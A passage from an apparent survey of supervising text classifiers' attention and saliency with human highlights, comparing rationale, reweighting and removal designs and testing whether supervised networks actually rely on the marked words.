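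Adding more reports gave the best result in every column. For the standard transformer, it raised accuracy by 1.8 points, compared with 0.3 for adding rationales. The advantage was smaller with phrase attention, where rationales produced most of the gain in macro F1. The extra reports also moved the network's word-level attention towards the specialists' highlights about as much as the rationales did, although no one had marked the relevant words in those reports.

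Small numbers of rationales helped even less, and overall performance generally fell when the researchers added 100, 500 or 1,000 for each of ten common sites. The standard transformer's F1 for kidney cancer was 0.521 without rationales, 0.522 with 100 per site, 0.554 with 500 and 0.432 with 1,000. This does not contradict the theory that explanations help most when data are scarce, because only the rationales were scarce and the network still had all 87,252 labelled reports.

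The comparison has two limits. The specialists highlighted text only in reports where they disagreed with an automatic system's first choice, so the highlights come from unusually difficult or misleading reports. The study also matched the number of annotations but not the time they took.

Joshi and colleagues measured annotation time for short film reviews. Annotators took an average of 141 seconds to label a review, 110 seconds to highlight one whose label they already knew, and 263 seconds to do both. Highlighting took only about a fifth less time than labelling, and combining the tasks saved no time. The researchers estimated that, starting from 1,000 labelled reviews, 30 minutes of highlighting improved a network about as much as 24 hours of labelling. They concluded that highlights are the better choice for small budgets and labels for large ones.

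The evidence for the small-budget claim is weak. Thirty minutes is enough time to highlight only 16 reviews. One measure was the percentage of reviews that the network classifies correctly both before and after an edit that reverses their meaning. It was 71.8% at the start, 72.2% after 30 minutes of highlighting and 71.6% after 24 hours of labelling, with spreads of 4 to 9 points between runs. The two options were equal on this measure because neither had a detectable effect.

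Larger budgets gave a clearer result. After 48 hours, the score was 73.4% with highlighting, 77.1% with labelling and 78.7% with both on new reviews. Metzner and colleagues likewise recommend labelling more documents when accuracy is the goal, and using rationales when none are left to label.

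## Training a separate predictor of what matters

Attention supervision trains the weights that the classifier already uses to combine its vectors, whereas a saliency predictor has its own output. In its simplest form, the predictor is a small layer followed by a sigmoid, which turns each unit's vector into a probability pᵢ that the unit matters. It is trained with binary cross-entropy. Whether this improves the answers depends on how the classifier uses the probabilities.

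### Three ways to connect the predictor to the classifier

In a multi-task design, the predictor and the classifier share only an encoder. *Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness for Joint Text Classification and Rationale Extraction* (2021) describes such a network. One advantage is that texts without highlights can still train the classifier. But the classifier never receives the predictor's output, so the highlights can affect its answer only by changing the shared encoder. *Plausible Extractive Rationalization through Semi-Supervised Entailment Signal* (2024) argues that sharing creates a form of dependency, since the encoder has to support both outputs. The two outputs could still draw on different parts of each vector the encoder produces.

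In a reweighting design, the prediction changes how much each unit contributes. Fu and Rizoiu (2026), in *Less Is Moral*, detect moral themes in text by mixing the encoder's attention weight αᵢ with the predictor's share rᵢ:

aᵢ = (1 − β)αᵢ + βrᵢ

The network learns β, which lies between 0 and 1. If αᵢ is 0.05 and rᵢ is 0.40, the unit's weight is 0.33 at β = 0.8 and falls to 0.05 as β approaches 0, so training can remove the prediction's influence by lowering β.

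Deleting the selected words lowered the model's confidence by 0.25 with rationale supervision and by 0.04 without it, which suggests that the supervised model relied on the words it selected. The smaller drop may only mean that the unsupervised model selected the wrong words, since its selections overlapped little with human highlights. Supervision raised F1 by between 0 and 0.07 across nine tests. An older system, in *Technical report on Conversational Question Answering* (2019), multiplies each token's vector by its predicted probability but also passes on an unweighted summary of the text, so the classifier can easily bypass the prediction.

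In a removal design, the predictor selects some units and the classifier receives only those. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) traces the idea to Lei and colleagues in 2016 and says it ensures that the selected words were responsible for the answer. The classifier cannot ignore the selection, but the design can still fail in two ways. The predictor may keep nearly everything, or it may signal the answer through its choice of words, for example by keeping a comma in positive reviews and a full stop in negative ones. The answer then depends on the selected words, but those words don't explain it.

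*Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2022) compared multi-task and removal designs built on BERT. In FEVER, the network checks a claim against a passage, and in MultiRC, it judges whether a proposed answer to a question about a passage is right. At test time, the researchers added a misleading sentence to each passage, such as "Jason Bourne was unmarried" for the claim "Jennifer Lopez was married". The table gives accuracy in percent.

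| What the classifier sees | Human highlights in training | FEVER | FEVER, misleading sentence | MultiRC | MultiRC, misleading sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text | No | 90.7 | 77.9 | 70.7 | 63.0 |
| Whole text (multi-task) | Yes | 91.9 | 77.1 | 71.5 | 64.0 |
| Selected sentences | No | 87.8 | 82.6 | 65.4 | 63.6 |
| Selected sentences | Yes | 90.2 | 81.4 | 68.7 | 63.7 |

Multi-task training helped slightly on clean text but gave almost no protection against the misleading sentence. The removal design was less accurate on clean text but more robust to the misleading sentence. Adding human highlights to the removal design recovered much of the lost accuracy but didn't make the network more robust, because the supervised selector chose the misleading sentence more often (59% of the time on MultiRC, compared with 36% without highlights). It had probably learned to find sentences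 that resemble the claim or question.

Chen and colleagues then inserted random Wikipedia sentences into the training passages and penalised the predictor for selecting them. On attacked FEVER passages, accuracy rose by 4.7 points in the removal design with highlights but by only 1.6 points in the multi-task design, where the classifier still receives the text that the predictor does not select.

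### Why missing words cost more than extra ones

Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2022), in *What to Learn, and How*, investigated why human highlights had so rarely improved accuracy. They trained a BERT classifier on whole texts, then tested it on only the highlighted words. Accuracy rose from 68.1% to 73.9% on MultiRC, but fell from 90.2% to 89.4% on FEVER and from 89.7% to 73.9% on E-SNLI, the highlighted version of SNLI. So even a perfect predictor of the highlights would have helped this classifier on only one of the three datasets.

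These figures can be too low or too high. Reducing a text to its highlights lowers accuracy because the result is unlike the training data. Highlights can also raise accuracy by giving away the answer, as in E-SNLI, where annotators followed different highlighting rules for different answers.

The researchers next altered the MultiRC highlights at random. Dropping about 40% of the highlighted words eliminated the highlights' advantage over the full text, whereas adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm.

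A simplified version of one of their examples shows why. A ten-sentence story comes with the question "How many people did Susan call?" The answer requires two sentences, "She called all of her friends" and "She has five friends". One selector keeps only the first of these, and another keeps both plus three irrelevant sentences. The first selector classifies nine of the ten sentences correctly and the second classifies seven, so the first has the lower loss if every error counts equally. But only the second selection contains enough information for a competent classifier to answer "five".

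Chen and colleagues' results are consistent with this, even when the extra sentence is designed to mislead. With their removal design without human highlights, accuracy on attacked FEVER passages was 91.1% when the selector kept only the right sentence, 83.3% when it also kept the misleading one, and 77.7% when it kept neither. The three groups contain different passages, so the comparison is only rough.

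Carton and colleagues report an exception in the 2021 version of their paper. After they trained BERT on both full texts and highlights, extra words hurt more than missing ones on E-SNLI. Its texts average only 24 tokens, so a few extra words can restore most of the sentence.

Highlights also differ in whether they contain enough information to answer correctly. On MultiRC, BERT answered correctly from the highlights alone in 74% of cases. With the full text, it would have answered 27% of the other cases correctly. Replacing the full text with highlights therefore made about 7% of all answers wrong and corrected about 13%, a net gain of 6 points. In one FEVER passage with an insufficient highlight, the claim is that Legendary Entertainment is a subsidiary of Warner Bros., but the annotator left out the statement that Legendary belongs to the Wanda Group.

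### Changing the selector's loss

Carton and colleagues tested four changes to a removal design in which one BERT selects words and a second BERT classifies. To keep the selection differentiable, they used Gumbel softmax, which adds random noise to the scores and produces a value pᵢ close to 0 or 1 for each word. The second BERT receives pᵢeᵢ + (1 − pᵢ)e_mask, where eᵢ is the word's vector and e_mask is the vector BERT uses for a hidden word.

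The first change multiplies the loss on highlighted words by a weight w of 1, 3 or 5. Suppose annotators would highlight a certain kind of word with probability q. The expected loss is

−[wq log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)]

and it is smallest at p = wq/(wq + 1 − q). With w = 1, this is just q. With w = 5, a word with a 30% chance of being highlighted gets p = 0.68. The selector now favours keeping any word with q above 1/(1 + w), which is one in six instead of one in two, so it misses fewer needed words and keeps more unneeded ones.

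The other changes were:

- Sentence-level selection averages the scores within each sentence and keeps or drops the whole sentence.
- Importance embeddings leave every word visible and add a learned vector that tags it as selected or not. This turns removal into a form of reweighting, and Carton and colleagues warn that it gives only a "weak guarantee" that the classifier uses the selected words.
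- Selective supervision applies the highlight loss only to texts that the classifier can answer from the human highlights alone.

They trained 72 combinations each for MultiRC and FEVER and 36 for E-SNLI. In the table, the first figure is accuracy and the second is the F1 of the selected words against the human highlights, both in percent.

| Model | MultiRC | FEVER | E-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT on the whole text | 68.1 / – | 90.2 / – | 89.7 / – |
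| Selector without highlights | 67.2 / 22.2 | 88.3 / 22.6 | 88.9 / 40.6 |
| Selector with ordinary highlight loss | 67.0 / 46.5 | 90.7 / 68.4 | 87.8 / 58.7 |
| Best combination | 71.2 / 57.1 | 91.5 / 81.2 | 90.1 / 59.6 |

How well a model predicts highlights is a poor measure of how well it answers. On MultiRC, training with the ordinary highlight loss doubled agreement with annotators but left accuracy unchanged. On E-SNLI, agreement rose by 18 points while accuracy fell by one point.

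The best combinations beat plain BERT by 3.1, 1.3 and 0.4 points, though the last gain is not statistically significant. Each combination was the best of many tried, which somewhat inflates its measured gain. A regression over all the models is less affected by this selection. On MultiRC, its estimated gains are 1.7 points from heavier weights, 1.5 from sentence-level selection and 1.2 from importance embeddings.

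All three winners use importance embeddings, so their classifiers could ignore the selection. Strict removal came within 0.2 points of them on every dataset. But on E-SNLI it did so through the first loophole. The selector had 100% recall and 20% precision, so it kept nearly the whole text.

Selective supervision made no clear difference to accuracy on MultiRC and lowered accuracy on the other two datasets. The selector also became worse at finding the highlights that suffice, perhaps because it had fewer examples to learn from.

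### Does a sufficient rationale help more?

Carton and colleagues' accuracy gains were largest on MultiRC, followed by FEVER and then E-SNLI, the same order as the value of the highlights in their first test. This suggests that a team could measure sufficiency first and collect highlights only where they look promising. Kamp and colleagues tested the idea more widely, on 14 versions of six tasks with four models: BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo.

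They measured sufficiency, learnability and benefit for each pairing. Sufficiency was the fall in the model's confidence when its input was only the highlighted words. Learnability was how well a separate token classifier could find those words, compared with giving every token the more common label. Benefit was the F1 of a network with attention supervision divided by its F1 without that supervision.

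Attention supervision raised average F1 in 27 of the 56 pairings, and the improvement was consistent across runs in only 10. One of the largest gains was in BERT's F1 at recognising arguments on unfamiliar topics, which rose by 14%, from 0.69 to about 0.79. On familiar topics, it rose by 1%. The other three models got worse on the unfamiliar topics.

How well a model could learn to predict the highlights was not a reliable guide to whether supervising attention with them would help. On short film reviews, BERT's token classifier beat its baseline by 60% at predicting the highlights, but supervising attention with the same highlights left the F1 for sentiment unchanged at 0.90.

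Across the six tasks, sufficiency had no correlation with learnability. Its strongest correlation with benefit was −0.49, for BERT. The researchers had expected a negative correlation, but with six data points this one is far from significant (p = 0.33), and a real but moderate relationship could easily go undetected.

Kamp and colleagues also looked at individual texts and found, contrary to their expectations, that predictions tended to be more accurate where the highlights were least sufficient. Much of this follows from the measure itself. Sufficiency is measured by how far confidence in the correct answer falls when the model sees only the highlights instead of the full text. A fall of more than 0.5, such as from 0.9 to 0.3, is possible only if the full-text confidence was above 0.5, and with two classes that means the prediction was right. The pattern is therefore weak evidence about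 the highlights. The failure of selective supervision is more direct evidence that choosing sufficient rationales does not guarantee a benefit.

### Turning highlights into attention

A saliency predictor can also produce better labels for attention supervision. In *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales*, Bao, Chang and colleagues (2018) observe that a highlight marks whole phrases equally, while a trained network concentrates on a few words within them. In the hotel review "not the cleanest rooms but bed was clean", for example, useful attention falls on "cleanest", "rooms" and "clean".

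Their targets are what they call "oracle" attention, meaning the attention of a network trained on plentiful labelled data. This differs from an oracle label, since nothing guarantees that the network attends to the right words. The method has four steps:

1. Train attention-based classifiers on a source domain with many labels, here about 113,000 training labels for the look, aroma and palate of beers.
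2. Train a predictor to reproduce their attention from the text and its highlights. Human highlights would be too expensive at this scale, so an automatic selector of the kind Lei and colleagues designed supplies them.
3. Make the predictor's input vectors similar for beer and hotel reviews, using unlabelled hotel reviews, so that the mapping carries over.
4. Apply the predictor to 200 hotel reviews with human highlights, and use the resulting weights to supervise a new classifier's attention.

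The table gives average accuracy over three aspects of each product, with 200 labelled target reviews per aspect. In the beer column, the source is the other two aspects of beer.

| Target for attention | Beer | Hotels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4 | 84.9 |
| Human highlights | 75.4 | 85.2 |
| Predicted attention | 77.6 | 88.4 |
| "Oracle" attention | 78.0 | 90.0 |

On hotels, the human highlights added 0.3 points and the attention derived from them added 3.5. The derived attention was also about twice as close to the "oracle" attention, with an average cosine distance of 0.28 compared with 0.57 for the highlights. Regularisation could explain some of the gain, because Bao and colleagues did not test random highlights, and random tokens helped BERT at this training size of 200 examples in Herrewijnen and colleagues' experiments. But a pure regularisation effect should have appeared with the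 human highlights too, so the better targets probably did matter.

An attention-based classifier trained without highlights needed 800, 3,100 or 1,900 labelled hotel reviews, depending on the aspect, to match the performance achieved with 200 highlighted ones. Highlighting helped much more here than Metzner and colleagues found for pathology reports, but only a team that already has a large labelled dataset in a related domain can get this benefit.

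### Turning attention into highlights

In *Learning to Explain*, Mihaila (2026) trains ExpNet to predict human saliency labels from a model's attention, instead of using the labels to train the attention. For each token, ExpNet takes 24 attention weights from the final layer of a frozen, trained BERT classifier: the weight from the classification token to that token in each of the 12 heads, and the weight in the reverse direction. A network with 16 hidden units and 417 parameters in total converts these weights into a probability that a person would highlight the token. Because BERT's own parameters never change, ExpNet cannot make BERT more accurate or correct its reliance on a spurious correlation.

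Mihaila trained ExpNet on two tasks and tested it on a third, comparing its selections with human highlights. It had a higher F1 than all 13 other methods on each task:

| Method | Film reviews | Grammatical errors | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |
| Best established explanation method | 0.350 | 0.356 | 0.396 |
| Random selection | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |

ExpNet's lead on grammatical errors is less impressive than it looks, because random selection beat every established method on that task. The lower end of ExpNet's 95% confidence interval is 0.389, barely above the score for random selection. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, produced the training highlights for film reviews and grammar, although people annotated the test texts.

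All of these scores measure agreement with human labels, and Mihaila did not test whether BERT's predictions depend on the selected tokens. As Jacovi and Goldberg warned, human labels cannot show this. Mihaila also trained and tested ExpNet only on texts that BERT had classified correctly, so we don't know how useful ExpNet is for diagnosing errors.

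## Does the model rely on what it was taught to attend to?

Even when supervised attention matches the highlights, the network may still base its answers on other words. Ferreira and colleagues argue that a match is necessary but not sufficient for the network to rely on the highlighted words. If the guided scores move towards the labels but the non-guided scores do not, training has probably lowered the attention loss without changing how the network classifies.

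### How attention can change while the answer stays the same

In the two-token text "dull film", "dull" again has a sentiment value of −3 and "film" a value of 0.5. If the lower layers have already averaged the two tokens, both positions hold −1.25 when they reach the top layer, which then outputs −1.25 whatever its attention weights are. The AUC against a highlight on "dull" is 0 when the weights are 0.1 on "dull" and 0.9 on "film", and 1 when they are reversed. In both cases the output is the same, and half of the influence on it comes from the original word "dull".

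Mixing is usually less complete. If each position keeps 60% of its own token and takes 40% from the other, the position of "dull" holds −1.6 and that of "film" holds −0.9. Raising the top-layer weight on "dull" from 0.1 to 0.9 then moves the output from −0.97 to −1.53. The share of "dull" in the output rises only from 0.42 to 0.58, because part of "dull" also reaches the top layer through the position of "film". A network can therefore rely on "dull" while its top layer attends mostly to "film", so even the claim that a match is necessary holds only loosely for top-layer attention.

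Mixing can also hide a spurious correlation. Suppose the text is "dull Smith", where Smith is the director, and the lower layers fill the position of "dull" with 10% "dull" and 90% "Smith". If the top layer puts all its attention on that position, the attention loss is zero, but 90% of the output comes from "Smith".

A transformer can also bypass its top-layer attention. In each layer, a residual connection adds a position's previous vector to its new one. The classification token's vector may therefore already contain most of the information needed for classification from the lower layers. In that case, its top-layer attention adds little.

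*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu et al., 2019) used gradients to measure how strongly BERT mixes information across tokens. A token's contribution to the vector at its own position fell with every layer, although it usually remained the largest single contribution. Top-layer attention weights therefore apply to vectors that mix information from different words.

Brunner and colleagues also proved that different weights can give the same output even without mixing. In the earlier example, "a dull film", the weights 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24 give an average of −1.89, and so do 0.30, 0.64 and 0.06. This can happen whenever a text has at least two more tokens than the vectors in an attention head have entries. BERT's heads use vectors with 64 entries, so the weights for a 100-token text can vary in at least 35 independent directions without affecting the output. They propose subtracting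 the part of the weights that has no effect. In BERT's middle layers, this removed a large peak of attention to the separator token.

Later work qualifies the proof. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) points out that attention weights come from a softmax of query and key products, so the size of the keys also limits which alternative weights a network can produce. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) notes that the corrected weights may no longer form a probability distribution, and proposes a different correction that ensures they do.

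Wiegreffe and Pinter object that a trained network might never produce such alternative weights. This objection is weaker here because attention supervision trains a network to produce particular weights. If the network can produce weights that match the highlights and leave the answer unchanged, training pushes it toward them.

### Guiding the top layer or the whole network

Ferreira and colleagues distinguish local attribution methods, which use a single layer, from global ones, which trace the input through all or most of the network. Top-layer attention is local. Attention rollout is a global method that combines the attention tables of all layers. If A is a layer's table of weights, averaged over heads, and I is the identity matrix, which stands for the residual connection, then

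rollout = Ā_L · Ā_{L−1} · … · Ā₁, where Ā = ½A + ½I

The row for the classification token gives each input token's score. In the partly mixed example, multiplying the top-layer weights 0.9 and 0.1 by the lower layer's 60/40 table gives the true shares, 0.58 and 0.42. Even if the top layer put all its weight on "dull", the word's rollout score would be only 0.60. Training would have to change the lower layer too for the score to match a label of 1.

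With top-layer guidance, the gradient of the attention loss reaches the lower layers only through the vectors that the top layer scores. With rollout, every layer's attention weights are factors in the product, so the gradient reaches each layer's weights directly. Rollout is still an approximation, since it leaves out the size of the vectors and everything the feed-forward layers do.

The researchers trained BigBird on 6,920 sentences from SST, with 15 runs for each method. The guided attribution was top-layer attention, rollout or input × gradient, which multiplies each token's vector by the gradient of the output. They used two other methods, ALTI and DecompX, only for checking. ALTI accounts for the vectors as well as the attention weights, and combines layers much as rollout does. DecompX splits every vector into the parts that come from each input token and carries these parts through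 the whole network, including the feed-forward layers. The version below also includes the classification head, the final layer that produces the answer.

The table gives the AUC against human highlights on SST's development set, multiplied by 100, after ordinary joint training with λ = 1.

| Guided attribution | Attention | Rollout | Input × gradient | ALTI | DecompX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 58.5 |
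| Top-layer attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 58.4 |
| Rollout | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 60.2 | 58.6 |
| Input × gradient | 44.6 | 27.6 | 53.8 | 61.7 | 58.0 |

Supervising top-layer attention raised the AUC of that attention by 43 points but did not change the AUC of DecompX. Scores for individual layers also showed an effect only in the top layer. Ferreira and colleagues call this "hacking" the loss, and suggest that the network keeps using other words in lower layers, where the attention loss does not apply.

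ALTI is a partial exception. Its rise of 5.5 points is about twice the spread between runs, so it is probably real. But ALTI's calculation includes the top-layer weights, so some of the rise may just reflect the changed map.

Rollout and input × gradient guidance barely changed even their own scores. Training on the attention loss alone raised rollout's AUC to 89.4, so the network could learn the labels. In joint training, however, matching them better made classification worse. The researchers also chose λ and the final checkpoint partly by classification performance, which favours settings where guidance interferes little. When they raised λ as far as 100, the rollout loss fell, but the classification loss rose more than it did with top-layer guidance.

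### Forcing the attention loss down

To find out what happens when the network really does match the labels, Ferreira and colleagues replaced the sum of two losses with a constraint:

minimise L_task, subject to L_attention ≤ b

They set b close to the lowest attention loss the network reached when trained on that loss alone. The usual way to solve such a problem is to minimise L_task + μ(L_attention − b), where μ grows while the attention loss is above b and shrinks when it is below. In effect, training keeps raising λ until the network matches the labels. For rollout, the lowest attainable loss on the development set was 0.032. Joint training had stopped at 0.064, and constrained training reached 0.033.

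| Constrained attribution | Attention | Rollout | Input × gradient | ALTI | DecompX | Test F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 58.5 | 94.4 |
| Top-layer attention | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 57.6 | 94.5 |
| Rollout | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 87.9 | 76.9 | 91.1 |
| Input × gradient | 63.9 | 42.9 | 81.5 | 74.8 | 61.3 | 91.6 |

Top-layer attention now matched the highlights almost as well as it could. F1 did not fall, but DecompX did not improve either. Constraining rollout moved every method towards the highlights, and the change extended through all the layers. The best evidence is DecompX's rise from 58.5 to 76.9. ALTI's 87.9 is less independent evidence, because ALTI combines layers in much the same way as rollout, which training had forced to match the highlights. Constraining rollout also lowered test F1 by more than three points.

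Constraining input × gradient gave less consistent results. Only about one run in three lowered both losses, so the researchers had to train extra networks to obtain 15 usable ones.

### Reliance and out-of-distribution accuracy

Researchers have often explained better results on new data by saying that supervised networks rely more on the right words. Ferreira and colleagues' F1 scores on four other sets of reviews do not support this:

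| Training | Long film reviews | Yelp | IMDb | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No supervision | 91.0 ± 4.4 | 94.4 | 91.2 | 83.9 |
| Attention, joint | 93.1 ± 2.4 | 95.1 | 91.9 | 84.1 |
| Rollout, joint | 92.7 ± 2.7 | 94.8 | 91.9 | 84.2 |
| Attention, constrained | 90.6 ± 4.8 | 94.5 | 90.7 | 83.4 |
| Rollout, constrained | 89.6 ± 2.7 | 92.4 | 89.2 | 81.4 |

Joint training gave small gains on all four sets, partly because fewer runs turned out badly. Rollout guidance produced nearly the same gains as attention guidance, although it left the results of every attribution method almost unchanged. The gains also disappeared when the constraint made top-layer attention match the highlights more closely. Across runs, a closer match to the highlights did not predict a higher F1 on new data, whether the researchers measured the match on SST or on the new reviews. They conclude that stronger reliance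 on highlighted words does not seem to cause the out-of-distribution gains. Regularisation fits these results better, and it could also explain why random tokens helped BERT in Herrewijnen and colleagues' experiments.

The constrained rollout network is weaker evidence that such reliance does harm. Its F1 fell by 3.3 points on SST and by only 1.4 to 2.5 points on the other sets, so the constraint seems to have damaged classification in general, with no extra loss on new data. The constraint was also extreme, because it required nearly the best possible match to labels that weight all marked words equally. A milder increase in reliance might still help.

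The new reliance only partly carried over to Yelp reviews. On 50 reviews, using highlights that a language model drafted and the researchers corrected, constraining rollout raised the DecompX score from 59.5 to 65.5, about a third of the gain on SST. The study covers only one pretrained network and one task, so the results could differ for others.

### Earlier reports of more faithful attention

Two earlier studies reached more favourable conclusions. In *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019) trained a recurrent network to judge the relation between two things in a sentence. For "Socialized medicine will hurt Medicare and is too expensive", the correct answer is that socialized medicine is bad for Medicare. The network attended to "Medicare" when trained without attention supervision and to "hurt" when trained with it.

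The GFBF dataset records whether one thing is good or bad for another, with highlights that average under two words. The MPQA dataset records one party's attitude to something, with highlights of more than four words. When the network only had to classify relations already known to exist, attention supervision with KL divergence raised accuracy from 80.4% to 88.7% on GFBF and from 62.4% to 68.7% on MPQA. Training it to predict the highlights as a second output helped less, giving 85.1% and 63.0%.

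To test faithfulness, Zhong and colleagues masked each word in turn and found the one whose masking most reduced the network's confidence. They then measured how far down the attention ranking that word was. On GFBF, supervision reduced the average from 8.5 words to 2.0 for correct predictions, and 100 highlights were enough to reduce it to 2.1. The attention on words ranked above the most influential one fell from 0.78 to 0.10.

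On MPQA, a reader checking words in order of attention still had to go through 17 to find the most influential one after supervision. Words ranked above it held 0.69 of the attention, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from a random ranking. Yet in about 700 comparisons, crowd workers preferred the supervised map 35% of the time and the unsupervised one 18%, and called the rest a draw. The researchers suspect that MPQA's long highlights contain words the network does not need, such as "over" in "dissatisfaction over".

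The GFBF result shows that attention became a better guide to what the network uses, but the network may not have changed what it uses. Without supervision, it took 8.0 words down the attention ranking to find the human-highlighted word and 8.5 to find the most influential one. The network may already have relied on words like "hurt", and supervision may have moved its attention to them. The 8-point gain in accuracy suggests that something else changed too, but we can't tell what from the attention ranking.

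Chrysostomou and Aletras made a similar claim for BERT-type transformers in 2021, using labels that involved no human judgement. The labels were scores from TextRank, a keyword-finding algorithm that links word pieces that occur near each other in a text and gives high scores to those with many well-connected neighbours. These scores don't depend on the task. The researchers trained the last layer's attention towards them with λ of only 0.001 or 0.0001, and F1 stayed within 0.02 of its original value.

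They then deleted words in order of importance until the prediction changed. The table shows the average fraction of words they had to delete, so lower is better. Integrated gradients, a non-guided method, adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.

| Word scores | Film reviews | News | Clinical trials | MultiRC | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
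| Attention, ordinary training | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Attention, supervised | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Integrated gradients, ordinary training | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients, supervised | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.45 |

Across four attribution methods and five datasets, the fraction fell in every case except attention on news articles. Chrysostomou and Aletras, unlike Ferreira and colleagues, thus found that local guidance also changed the results for non-guided methods.

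One possible reason is that the supervised networks had become more fragile, so deleting words in any order would change their answers sooner. Deleting words at random from the supervised networks' inputs would test this, but the main results include only one random-deletion figure per dataset. Fragility is probably not the whole explanation, because on MultiRC the fraction fell by 0.21 for attention but only 0.09 for integrated gradients.

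In a second test, the researchers trained new classifiers on only the 10% or 20% of words with the highest attention. Supervision raised F1 from 0.83 to 0.87 on film reviews and from 0.48 to 0.53 on tweets, but did not improve it on the other three datasets. When they supervised attention towards equal weights instead, F1 was 0.82 and 0.43, so the gains depended on the TextRank scores. This test measures how informative the selected words are to a new classifier, which may not use them as the original network did.

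### What differs between the studies

The two earlier studies test whether attention identifies the words a network depends on, whereas Ferreira and colleagues test whether the network depends on the words people marked. The findings conflict less than they appear to, because attention can become more faithful by moving to words the network already used.

Architecture probably also matters. In Zhong and colleagues' network, the classifier receives only the weighted average from a single attention layer. Information from an unattended word can reach the classifier only if the recurrent layers have copied it to another position. By contrast, BigBird's classifier receives a token that has passed through a dozen attention layers, each with residual connections around it.

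Depth had a different effect in the experiments of Nguyen and colleagues, who stacked one, three or five recurrent layers below a single attention layer. Attention matched the highlights less well as the number of layers increased, whatever loss they added. They suggest that deeper layers keep what the classifier needs but lose what distinguishes one token from another, and they doubt that attention in deep transformers can be plausible. That doubt is hard to reconcile with Ferreira and colleagues' result, in which top-layer attention in a deep transformer easily learned to match the highlights, although the rest of the network was difficult to change.

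The labels also differ in length. Zhong and colleagues used the same architecture on two datasets, and attention became faithful only where the highlights were a word or two long. Kamp and colleagues report that highlights in SST cover 46% of the average text. A network can match such broad labels without singling out the few words that decide the answer. But Zhong and colleagues' two datasets also differ in task, so the length of the highlights may not be the cause.

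### Attribution methods and deletion tests can be wrong

A defender of attention supervision can reply that DecompX and ALTI are imperfect and may miss real changes, so an unchanged score is only weak evidence that supervision failed to change what the model relies on. In the planted-punctuation experiment, for example, SHAP scores did not reflect improvements that were plain from BERT's predictions.

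Ferreira and colleagues have a partial answer. Before relying on their attribution methods, they ran deletion tests on the unsupervised network, and DecompX and ALTI identified its important words best. Both methods showed a large change when the researchers constrained rollout, so they can detect a shift of that size. They might still miss a smaller one, and AUC doesn't change if a word that already ranks first gains influence. The researchers did not repeat the deletion tests on supervised networks, where the methods might be less accurate.

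Deletion tests also have problems, one of which is that they can disagree. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues, 2025) supervised a single head in BERT's eighth layer. A measure of overlap with human highlights rose from 0.130 to 0.539. Comprehensiveness, the fall in confidence after deleting the words with the most attention, worsened slightly from 0.447 to 0.417. Sufficiency, the fall when only those words remain, improved from 0.057 to −0.013. The abstract calls the explanations more faithful, but only sufficiency supports that. A modest effect is to be expected, since the other 143 heads were free to carry information.

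Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, retrained this system with several kinds of label. They also computed "soft" versions of both measures, which disturb every word in proportion to its attention weight instead of deleting some words entirely. On Portuguese comments about politicians, the two versions rank the labels in opposite orders:

| Attention labels | Comprehensiveness | Soft comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Soft sufficiency |
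|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human highlights | 0.454 | 0.430 | −0.036 | 0.108 |
| Random tokens | 0.268 | 0.533 | 0.073 | 0.095 |

Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better, so human highlights do better than random tokens on both ordinary measures but worse on both soft ones. Muscato and colleagues used a single random seed, so the smaller differences may be noise, but a conclusion about faithfulness can clearly depend on how a researcher removes the words.

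Kamp and colleagues argue that sufficiency also depends on whether the surrounding words help or mislead the network. In one review from SST, a network was more confident on the highlight "the greatest family-oriented" than on the whole sentence. A good sufficiency score may therefore result from distracting context and be a poor measure of how much the network uses the highlight. They propose renaming sufficiency "contextual impact".

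### Interventions that would settle it

A researcher could test the attention map directly by running the supervised network on each input with the top-layer attention weights of an unsupervised one, leaving everything else unchanged. If the answers hardly change, the supervised map has little influence on them. This would distinguish a cosmetic change in attention from one that affects the answers without any attribution method, much as inserting correct weights did for Hupkes and colleagues' lookup tables.

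This test would not detect reliance that training has moved into the lower layers. To detect that, a researcher could block the lower layers' attention to unmarked words, so that the content of those words cannot reach the marked positions or the classification token. A network that relies on the marked words should then keep more of its accuracy than one trained without attention supervision. Blocking attention to an equal number of randomly chosen words would show how much of the lost accuracy comes from blocking attention itself.

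Editing the text gives the clearest result, because the input remains an ordinary sentence. Changing "another dull Smith film" to "another gripping Smith film" should reverse the prediction, but changing "Smith" to "Jones" should not. The comparison needs three networks: one trained with human highlights, one with randomly chosen tokens as highlights, and one without attention supervision. If human highlights teach a network to rely on the marked words, the network trained with them should respond more to changes in "dull" and less to changes in "Smith" than the other two.

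Herrewijnen and colleagues came closest to this design when they reversed their planted punctuation, but their test measured reliance on a cue outside the highlights. Matching edits to the highlighted words would show whether the network had come to use them instead.

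## Images with masks and human-drawn regions

Many image datasets already include masks of the relevant objects, and segmentation models can now draw them automatically, so masks are often easier to get as saliency labels than highlighted text. Researchers can also test directly what an image network relies on by photographing familiar objects against unfamiliar backgrounds and checking whether accuracy drops.

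### Soft attention and gradient maps

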